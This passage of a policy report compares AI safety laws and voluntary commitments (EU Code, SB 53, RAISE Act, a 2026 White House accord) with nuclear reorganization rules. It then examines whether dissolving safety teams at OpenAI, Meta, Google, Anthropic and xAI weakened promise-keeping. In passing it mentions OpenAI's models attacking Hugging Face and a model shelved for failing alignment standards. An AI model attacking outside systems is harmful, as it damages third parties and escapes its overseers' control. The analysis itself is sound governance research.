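The Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and have them recalled were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act. A company that leaves the Code but complies with the Act in another way does not owe this fine.

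California followed in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies its main duties to developers of the largest models that have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices it uses to ensure that it carries out its safety processes. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", which the law does not define, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

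SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the state's attorney general enforces it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. That is a small amount for the companies concerned. Meta would spend $1 million on capital projects about every four minutes at the low end of its 2026 forecast. However, the penalty applies to each violation, and an enforcement action could also hurt a company's reputation.

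The law's most useful feature for safety commitments is that it allows penalties for large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks. Promises that were once voluntary therefore become enforceable, if they are specific enough for a court to tell whether the company kept them.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The bill the legislature passed in June would have required each developer to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, which refers to governance practices and leaves the choice of people to the company. New York added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and gave them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first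 violation and $3 million for a later one. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The most recent promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

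The accord is more specific than the 2023 White House promise to empower safety teams. It sets a date, and anyone can check whether a company has a team and an auditor. But the companies have to create their teams before they know what standards the teams must meet. A company could also satisfy the December deadline by giving an existing group a new title. And a duty to form a team does not require the company to keep it.

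| Rule | What it requires about responsibility | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Defined responsibilities, appropriate resources, and reasons for changes to the framework | European Commission, through the AI Office | None for leaving the voluntary Code; for breaking the AI Act, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53, in force January 2026 | A published description of internal governance, and reasons for material changes within 30 days | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
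| RAISE Act, due in force January 2027 | A published framework similar to California's | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | Nobody has legal power to enforce it | None |

### When the head of Preparedness leaves

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian law and the EU Code. The document is separate from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Its chapter on changes lists who may propose an update, including the Safety Advisory Group, the head of Safety Systems, the head of Preparedness and the general counsel. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process, and the company presents material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of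 its Irish subsidiary.

About two months later, Dylan Scandinaro left the post of head of Preparedness, which led to the August dispute over whether the team still existed. Whether OpenAI would have had to tell anyone about the vacancy depends on the rule.

**Licence Condition 36.** If OpenAI had run a nuclear site, it could have replaced Scandinaro with someone equally qualified without a full assessment, because ONR does not normally treat a like-for-like replacement as an organizational change. But OpenAI announced no immediate successor and divided the job by subject among several research leaders. ONR's guide recommends an assessment for long-standing vacancies and puts a significant transfer of key safety responsibilities in Category 2. OpenAI might have argued for Category 3 on the grounds that it was only moving responsibilities between groups, but ONR expects operators to choose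 the higher category in borderline cases.

To make a Category 2 change on 31 July, OpenAI would have had to write to the regulator by 3 July. Its justification would have listed each of Scandinaro's tasks, including looking at all the severe risks together, and the person taking it over. OpenAI might also have had to assess the workload of Saachi Jain, to whom the subject leads reported. A temporary arrangement would have needed an end date and a plan for what came next. The regulator would have seen all this before the move, though the public might not have.

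**The EU Code.** Under the Code, OpenAI would have had to update its framework if the vacancy made the description of responsibilities out of date. The public version gives the head of Preparedness only the right to propose changes, a right several other people share, so it remained accurate after Scandinaro moved. Its section on responsibility assigns compliance to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, and not to any post within them. The full version that the AI Office receives may be more specific. If it gives duties to the head of Preparedness, OpenAI would have had to revise it and explain why.

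The vacancy would have required an early reassessment only if OpenAI had reasonable grounds to think it materially weakened the framework. The company makes that judgment first, and senior people were covering the work, so OpenAI could reasonably have waited for the annual review.

The July merger is harder to reconcile with the Code than the vacancy is. Mia Glaese oversees both research and safety, so she could not be the separate monitoring executive in the Code's detailed scheme. OpenAI could give that role to someone else, perhaps its chief compliance officer, or argue that a different arrangement works equally well.

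**SB 53 and the RAISE Act.** California's SB 53 almost certainly did not require OpenAI to report the vacancy. OpenAI had not modified its framework, and nothing in the framework required the head of Preparedness to do anything. If OpenAI later deletes the post from the list, that will be a modification, but probably not a material one. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasons for material updates within 30 days, which matches the legal minimum. New York's RAISE Act was not in force in July, and it would probably give the same result.

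The companies had not yet signed the White House accord when Scandinaro moved. The accord requires OpenAI to have a safety team after 31 December, and OpenAI could count Safety Systems, which has a leader, as that team. Whether an empty post inside that team matters will depend on the standards due in January and on how closely the outside auditor checks.

In this case, only the nuclear rule would clearly have required an assessment, and the company would have had to complete it before the change. The EU Code might have led the company to explain the change afterwards, mostly to the regulator. What the American laws require depends on the wording of a document that the company writes.

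SB 53 could encourage companies to be vague about who does safety work, because a company that assigns specific duties to a specific post risks a penalty if the post falls vacant and nobody does the work. Meta, which listed duties for its director of alignment and risk, has taken on more of this risk than OpenAI, which assigned compliance to two legal entities. The EU Code partly counters this incentive by requiring companies to define responsibilities at every level, from the board down to the operational teams. But the Code's public summaries may be much less detailed than the documents the AI Office sees.

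### The case against copying the nuclear rule

AI companies probably restructure far more often than nuclear operators do. If each of Meta's four restructurings between May 2025 and March 2026 had required 20 working days' notice, the company would have waited 80 working days in total, or about 16 weeks. It could have used that time to plan, and ONR can let an operator go ahead sooner. Even so, the delay would have hurt a company trying to catch up with its rivals, and a rule in one country would not have slowed competitors elsewhere.

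Delay can also harm safety. OpenAI had good reason to move people quickly to monitoring and security after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A rule that slows every reorganization also slows the ones that correct a mistake. An AI version of such a rule would need an exception for emergencies, and companies would be tempted to call ordinary changes emergencies.

Setting a baseline is also harder in AI than in nuclear power. A nuclear operator can list the posts that keep a reactor safe because the reactor's dangers are well understood and many of the tasks stay the same for years. In AI, the tasks are still changing. By 2025, OpenAI had decided that a method it adopted in 2023 for judging safeguards was flawed. A rule that protected the posts of 2023 might have kept people working on tests that were no longer very informative.

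ONR's guide partly answers this objection. ONR accepts that a company building a new nuclear plant develops quickly and may not get its organization right the first time, and it wants a process flexible enough to allow for that. An AI company's safety team is more like a new plant's organization than like the staff of a power station that has run for decades. ONR also accepts a simpler process at low-hazard sites. But it still expects some assessment of the risks at both new plants and low-hazard sites.

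The hazards may also not be comparable. The nuclear and chemical rules draw on long experience of industrial accidents, some of them fatal, whereas nobody has shown that closing an AI safety team led to deaths. Much of the work described in the earlier cases, such as studying how Twitter cropped photos, has nothing to do with catastrophe. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's mission, would probably belong in Category 4.

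The argument is weaker for teams that test for severe risks, because the companies plan for harm on the scale of an industrial disaster. In its governance framework, OpenAI defines systemic risk to include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Fifty deaths is over three times the toll at Texas City. OpenAI may consider such an event unlikely, but nuclear operators also consider a serious release of radiation unlikely, and they still have to assess their reorganizations.

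A regulator would also need people who could judge whether a proposed change was safe. ONR has specialists in organizational capability. In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter warned that the AI Office was short of staff, and they wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. They complained that following developments at the frontier of AI was "nobody's job" there, the same lack of assigned responsibility that the Code tries to prevent in companies. But they expected the rules to cover only about five to 15 companies, so the number of serious reorganizations to review each year might be manageable.

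Such a rule is also harder to impose without a license. A nuclear operator accepts condition 36 because it cannot run a site otherwise, but none of the four AI measures requires a company to obtain a license before it trains a model. A government that wanted ONR's power to halt a reorganization would first have to give itself much broader power over AI companies, which would be controversial for reasons unrelated to safety teams.

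The benefits of the nuclear rule are hard to measure. ONR's guides explain how an assessment should work, and the accidents at Castleford and Texas City show why a company might need one, but none of this shows how many accidents the rule has prevented. Managers can also treat an assessment as a form to fill in after they have already decided, which is why ONR tells inspectors to interview staff and check a sample of changes in detail.

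A government could adopt the assessment without taking the power to halt a reorganization. It might require a company to complete the HSE's mapping exercise before dissolving or dividing a team named in its safety framework, and to send the result to a regulator. Before its September 2026 move, for example, Google would have had to list the tests its AI responsibility team ran and name the person responsible for each one afterwards. This would cost much less than a nuclear-style review and need not delay the reorganization by more than a few days. The company could still make a bad decision, but it would have to record who had taken over the work. However, the rule would cover only teams the company had chosen to name, so it would need something like the EU Code's requirement to define responsibilities.

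## Does reorganization weaken adherence whatever the company's legal form?

A rule that protects safety teams is worthwhile only if a company that loses such a team becomes less likely to keep its promises. The testable claim is that companies of every legal form keep a safety commitment less often after dissolving the team responsible for it than they keep comparable commitments whose teams remain.

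The claim fails if companies keep both kinds of commitment equally often. It also fails if the gap depends on legal form, for example if it appears in listed companies but not in companies under nonprofit control. If most shortfalls began before the reorganization, the gap may be real, but the reorganization probably did not cause it.

The commitments have to be comparable because some are harder to keep than others. Staff can write a safety report in some weeks, while a company that pauses development may lose its place in the market. If companies happen to dissolve the teams responsible for the harder commitments, those commitments will lapse more often even if losing the team makes no difference.

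### Which came first

The table counts full dissolution, transfers and the loss of a leader as changes to an owner. It leaves out Meta's Responsible Innovation team and OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams because no measurable public promise is known to have depended on them. For comparison, it adds Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok.

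| Company and commitment | Owner | Change to the owner | First known shortfall | Which came first | Legal form at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: apply its AI principles to products | Ethics and Society | October 2022 and March 2023 | None documented | Not applicable | Listed |
| Twitter: research on bias, with no dated promise | Machine-learning ethics team | November 2022 | None documented | Not applicable | Private, owned by Musk |
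| Meta: model cards for every Instagram model by the end of 2022 | Responsible AI, with Instagram Equity | November 2023 | None proved, but Meta left the target out of its January 2023 update | The omission | Listed, founder-controlled |
| Google: report on significant new models | No team named | Reviewers moved in January and April 2024 | March 2025 | Change | Listed, founder-controlled |
| OpenAI: a fifth of its July 2023 compute for alignment | Superalignment | May 2024 | Refused requests before May 2024 | Shortfall, if the refusals count as one | Nonprofit control |
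| OpenAI: report on significant new models | Safety teams, including Preparedness | Preparedness lost its head in March 2025 | February 2025 | Shortfall | Nonprofit control |
| OpenAI: tests and safeguards in its Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group and the head of safety | July 2026 | None documented | Not applicable | Public benefit corporation under nonprofit control |
| Google: tests for severe risks | AI responsibility team, in part | September 2026 | None documented | Not applicable | Listed, founder-controlled |
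| Meta: preparedness report with each frontier release | Director of Alignment and Risk | None known | April 2026, about three weeks late | Owner in place | Listed, founder-controlled |
| xAI: final safety framework by 10 May 2025 | Nobody named | Head of safety left in February 2026 | May 2025 | Shortfall | Private |
| xAI: be open about the risks of its models | Nobody named | Head of safety left in February 2026 | July 2025 | Shortfall | Private |
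| Anthropic: pause if its safeguards fall behind | Responsible Scaling Officer | None known | Pledge rewritten in February 2026 | Owner in place | Public benefit corporation |

Five of the twelve rows have both a change and a documented or reported shortfall, and in four of those the shortfall came first. The exception is Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google had not publicly given responsibility for such reports to the reviewers it moved. Another five rows have a change but no proven shortfall. In the last two, whoever was responsible for the commitment apparently stayed, but the company was still late or rewrote the promise.

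This timing is evidence against the idea that reorganization starts the lapses. Reorganization could still weaken adherence, because a company that was already lapsing might lapse more often afterwards. The lack of documented lapses also doesn't show that a company kept its commitments. Nobody outside Microsoft could say whether its product teams went on applying the AI principles as carefully as before, and OpenAI's and Google's most recent changes are only months old.

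### OpenAI before and after its conversion

OpenAI reorganized its safety teams both before and after it changed its legal form, which allows a comparison within one company.

Until October 2025, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit business. When OpenAI planned to restructure, former employees and several charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. Some feared that OpenAI would build AI more capable than people while no longer being accountable for its public mission. In May 2025, OpenAI said that the nonprofit's board would stay in control, an arrangement that Fortune (2025) described as unique among AI companies. Altman conceded that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company".

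The business then became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation that can list its shares and make deals with new partners. Lawyers, bankers and the two attorneys general took 18 months to negotiate the change, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. The conversion altered the company less than "for-profit" suggests, because the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and its Safety and Security Committee continued to oversee major releases.

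OpenAI's safety teams never had this kind of outside protection. Changing the company's legal form took a year and a half and required the involvement of two state officials, but its executives closed the Superalignment team within days of its leaders' resignations.

Before OpenAI changed its legal form, it dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, published its report on Deep Research late, and deleted the Preparedness team's duties from its framework. Since the change, it has dissolved the Mission Alignment team, merged safety into research, and split up the job of head of Preparedness. No documented shortfall in adherence has followed these later changes, and in September 2026 the company shelved a flagship model that had failed to meet its alignment standards.

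OpenAI's record has looked somewhat better since its conversion, but the conversion probably explains little of the improvement. California's SB 53 took effect about two months later and gave the company a legal reason to follow its own framework. OpenAI's models also became dangerous enough to draw attention from Congress. The July merger is too recent for a slow loss of knowledge to show.

The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that OpenAI dissolved the team behind its most specific pledge while under nonprofit control and reorganized further after adopting its new legal form.

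### Meta and Google

Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have almost the same legal form. Both are listed companies whose founders keep control through shares with extra votes. A founder with that control could protect a safety team from impatient investors or close it without consulting those investors.

Google and Meta both faced criticism over their safety reports in April 2025. Google told Fortune on 2 April that documents on Gemini 2.5 Pro were "forthcoming", but a week later it still had not published a model card. Critics complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail, according to Fortune (2025).

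Over the next year Meta restructured its AI work four times. By the end it had two named posts responsible for its safety framework and a report of more than 150 pages on Muse Spark. Google is not known to have moved its safety reviewers then, but it did not become much clearer about who was in charge. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, still could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

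Meta had more room to improve, and the same reviewers objected that its board has no power over individual releases and that the company enforces a non-disparagement agreement, which discourages people from speaking up. Still, of two companies with the same legal form, the one that reorganized more improved more, which is the opposite of what a simple version of the claim implies.

### Anthropic weakens a pledge with its owner in place

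In September 2023, Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that later versions kept both elements until 2026.

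On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new policy commits the company only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. Anthropic (2026) said the new version reinforced what had worked and made its decisions more transparent and accountable. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

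Some additions are substantial. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, provides for outside review of the company's risk reports and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The institute's reviewers still judged the framework the most detailed in the industry and credited it with keeping the scaling officer.

According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. It is more accurate to say that Anthropic rewrote its commitments, because the original policy provided for regular updates and the company announced the change with reasons, as the Seoul text requires. But a pledge to stop matters mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge because of competition, the pressure that the pledge was supposed to withstand.

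Anthropic is not known to have dissolved a safety team before the change. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 16 February that safety researchers had publicly quit Anthropic and OpenAI during the previous week. The policy is so long that Anthropic must have begun rewriting it well before then, so the resignations are unlikely to have caused the rewrite.

Anthropic's case matters because the claim compares companies that dissolved their safety teams with companies that kept them, and every weakened promise at a company that kept its team narrows the gap between the two groups. The institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative.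 The four companies differ in legal form and in how often they have reorganized, so neither difference explains why all four retreated.

### xAI before and after it joined SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. The company gave up that status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites CNBC. It signed the Seoul commitments the same month. The change attracted so little notice that Fortune still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation a year later.

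xAI's shortfalls began while it was still independent. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 but missed its own 10 May deadline for the final version, the watchdog group The Midas Project told Çelebi (2025) in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had never signed the White House commitments but had promised at Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results.

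Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges that xAI fired him that September, shortly before he was to brief its leaders on safety. He sued in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). His allegation, which is untested, also concerns the period before the merger.

In its December 2025 framework, xAI said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lied in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure (xAI, 2025). The honesty limit was lax, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would pass, but both limits were precise enough for an outsider to check.

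xAI then reorganized. By 11 February 2026, around the time it joined Musk's rocket company SpaceX, it had lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the co-founders was Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. Musk said the company had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

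Former employees gave The Verge a different account. One, quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*, called safety a "dead org" at xAI and said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". According to The Decoder, a source also said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. These accounts come from the same few anonymous interviews, so their repetition across outlets is not further evidence. If they are accurate, the founders' departure removed little safety work because xAI was doing little.

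The framework changed again in June, as a comparison with xAI (2026) shows.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 | No number |
| Lying on the MASK test | In fewer than half of cases | No number |
| People assigned to particular risks | Reduce them, watch for incidents and carry out periodic audits | Reduce them and watch for incidents |
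| Full risk assessment | No set interval | At least once a year |
| Condition for release | Benefits may outweigh a risk shown by a test | Only if xAI finds the risks acceptable |

The new condition for release is firmer in principle than the old one, but xAI decides what is acceptable, and outsiders no longer have a figure to check that decision against. The loss of xAI's head of safety may have contributed to this. But the June text closely follows the terms of the EU Code, and lawyers adapting the document to the Code might have produced much the same result even if every founder had stayed.

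Some safety work has continued under xAI's new owner, SpaceX, which launched a model with improved safeguards in September, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June, had found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Because xAI never had anyone properly responsible for its promises, it belongs in neither of the groups that the claim compares, though it does show that a company can miss its promises without dissolving a team.

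### What the scoring studies measure

Two projects have scored companies on a common scale. Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to the 16 signatories, for a total of 480 decisions. Two researchers made each decision separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole group settled the rest.

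The *AI Safety Index* covers safety practice more broadly. For the July 2026 edition, Future of Life Institute staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators and sent out a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Each expert graded only some of the areas and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0. The earlier scores in the table are from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

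| Company | Legal form, July 2026 | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | 80.0% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under nonprofit control | 83.3% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google | Listed, founder-controlled | 76.7% | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | Listed | 73.3% | Not graded | Not graded |
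| Meta | Listed, founder-controlled | 66.7% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | Did not sign | 1.17 | 0.65 |

OpenAI ranked first for keeping its promises to the White House at the end of the year in which it dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. It met 25 indicators and Anthropic met 24. That lead amounts to one scoring decision, and the study's two scorers initially disagreed on about one in four. Wang and colleagues found a clearer divide between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, which averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies, which averaged 40.7%.

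These scores cover only one point in time. Without scores from before each dissolution, nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have done better had it kept its teams, or whether Microsoft rose or fell to fourth place.

Having more than one edition of the index helps, but small changes in its scores mean little. The July edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new member joined the panel. Those differences could easily account for the changes of less than 0.1 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta's gain of 0.22 and xAI's loss of 0.52 are more substantial, but xAI's fall has several possible causes besides the departures. The company did not answer the survey, for the first time since the index began, and reviewers marked it down because people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

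A deeper problem with using the index to test this claim is that one indicator grades a company's legal structure and another covers whether it has clear owners for its risks. A company with a public mission and a stable safety team therefore scores higher by definition, whether or not it keeps its promises. The White House study has a milder form of the same problem, because one of its 30 indicators is whether a company empowers its safety team. Without that indicator, OpenAI would have met 25 of 29, or 86%, and still have come first.

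Whether a company counts as having kept a promise also depends on how strictly the scorer reads it. The Midas Project reported in February 2025 that most of the Seoul signatories, including Meta, had not fulfilled every component of what they promised, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta had published its framework before the deadline, so it passes if it only had to publish on time, but fails if it had to fulfill every component.

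### How little five companies can prove

Suppose someone ranks five companies from the least to the most reorganized, and again from the best to the worst at keeping promises. If reorganization and promise-keeping are unrelated, all 120 (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) orders of the second list are equally likely. Five companies make ten pairs, and a pair is reversed if the more reorganized company has the better record.

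| Reversed pairs | Orders out of 120 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8% |
| At most one | 5 | 4.2% |
| At most two | 14 | 11.7% |

Researchers usually look for a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. With five companies, at least nine of the ten possible pairs would have to fit the prediction to meet that standard.

The index scores show how easily such a result could mislead. Up to June 2026, the record includes no known reorganization of safety staff at Anthropic, one at xAI, three at Google and four at OpenAI, while Meta reorganized its safety staff or its whole AI operation seven times. Ranking the companies from fewest to most reorganizations puts four pairs in the opposite order from the July scores, and a random ranking would match the scores at least as well 41% of the time. Ranking them by the share of safety staff they had lost would be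 just as reasonable, and could move xAI from second place to last and leave only Google and OpenAI reversed. The probability would then drop to 4.2%, so moving a single company could make the result statistically significant.

Testing whether reorganization weakens adherence whatever the company's legal form is harder still, because five companies divided among three or four legal forms leave one or two in each. With only two, the more reorganized company would have the worse record half the time by luck.

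Counting individual commitments gives a larger sample. If companies kept 80% of commitments whose responsible team stayed and 50% of those whose team was dissolved, a study would need about 39 commitments in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The cases here supply about a dozen in all. Commitments made by the same company also tend to be kept or broken together, so the study would need more than 39 per group.

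### Other explanations

Competition is the explanation with the most direct support, because the companies cite it themselves. Anthropic cited it for dropping its pause commitment, and Musk and Pichai both justified reorganizations by the need for speed. If competition is the cause, companies should weaken the promises that delay a launch and keep the ones that are easy to keep, no matter who is responsible for them. If the cause is that nobody is responsible for the promises anymore, the easy ones should lapse too. Events fit competition better, because four companies retreated from pausing, while Google, Meta and OpenAI mostly kept publishing reports, sometimes late. But competition is nearly constant, so it can't alone explain why Meta's reports improved in a year when Meta was behind.

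Leaders' departures best explain weaker adherence at OpenAI, where Sutskever's absence beginning in November 2023 may have harmed Superalignment more than its later dissolution did. They explain it less well at xAI, where Ba left seven months after the company released Grok 4 without a report.

Vague promises also distort the comparison. Microsoft and Twitter have no documented shortfall partly because they had made few measurable promises, while xAI's missed deadline is documented because xAI had set a specific date. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Until companies do this, a study of this kind will find the most failures among those that made the clearest promises. The 2022 and 2023 dissolutions could have done damage that such a study would not detect.

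The most persuasive rival explanation is that a company's leaders come to care less about a commitment, which leads them both to neglect it and to reorganize the team responsible for it. At OpenAI, executives were refusing Superalignment's requests well before they dissolved the team. If the former employees are right about xAI, safety had stopped being a priority there long before the founders left. On this view, dissolving a team is a symptom of the leaders' lost interest, and a law that forced the company to keep the team would preserve a team that nobody listened to.

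A reorganization unrelated to safety would help show whether safety commitments lapse because they lose an owner or because the company gives them lower priority. If losing an owner is enough, commitments should lapse even when the company had no wish to neglect them. The closest example is Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind, and the first Gemini report after it was on time. This is only slight evidence for the lower-priority explanation, because the merger left the existing safety teams in place.

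Press attention may exaggerate the link between reorganizations and broken safety commitments. A dissolved safety team is newsworthy, and reporters who cover it have a reason to watch the same company for further broken promises. Quieter changes can go unnoticed, as xAI's change of legal form did. The bias is only partial, since reporters also covered the missing reports on Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither lapse followed the closure of a team responsible for those reports. Nobody has measured the size of the bias. A study could avoid it by checking every signatory's promises on the same dates, whether or not the company had been in the news.
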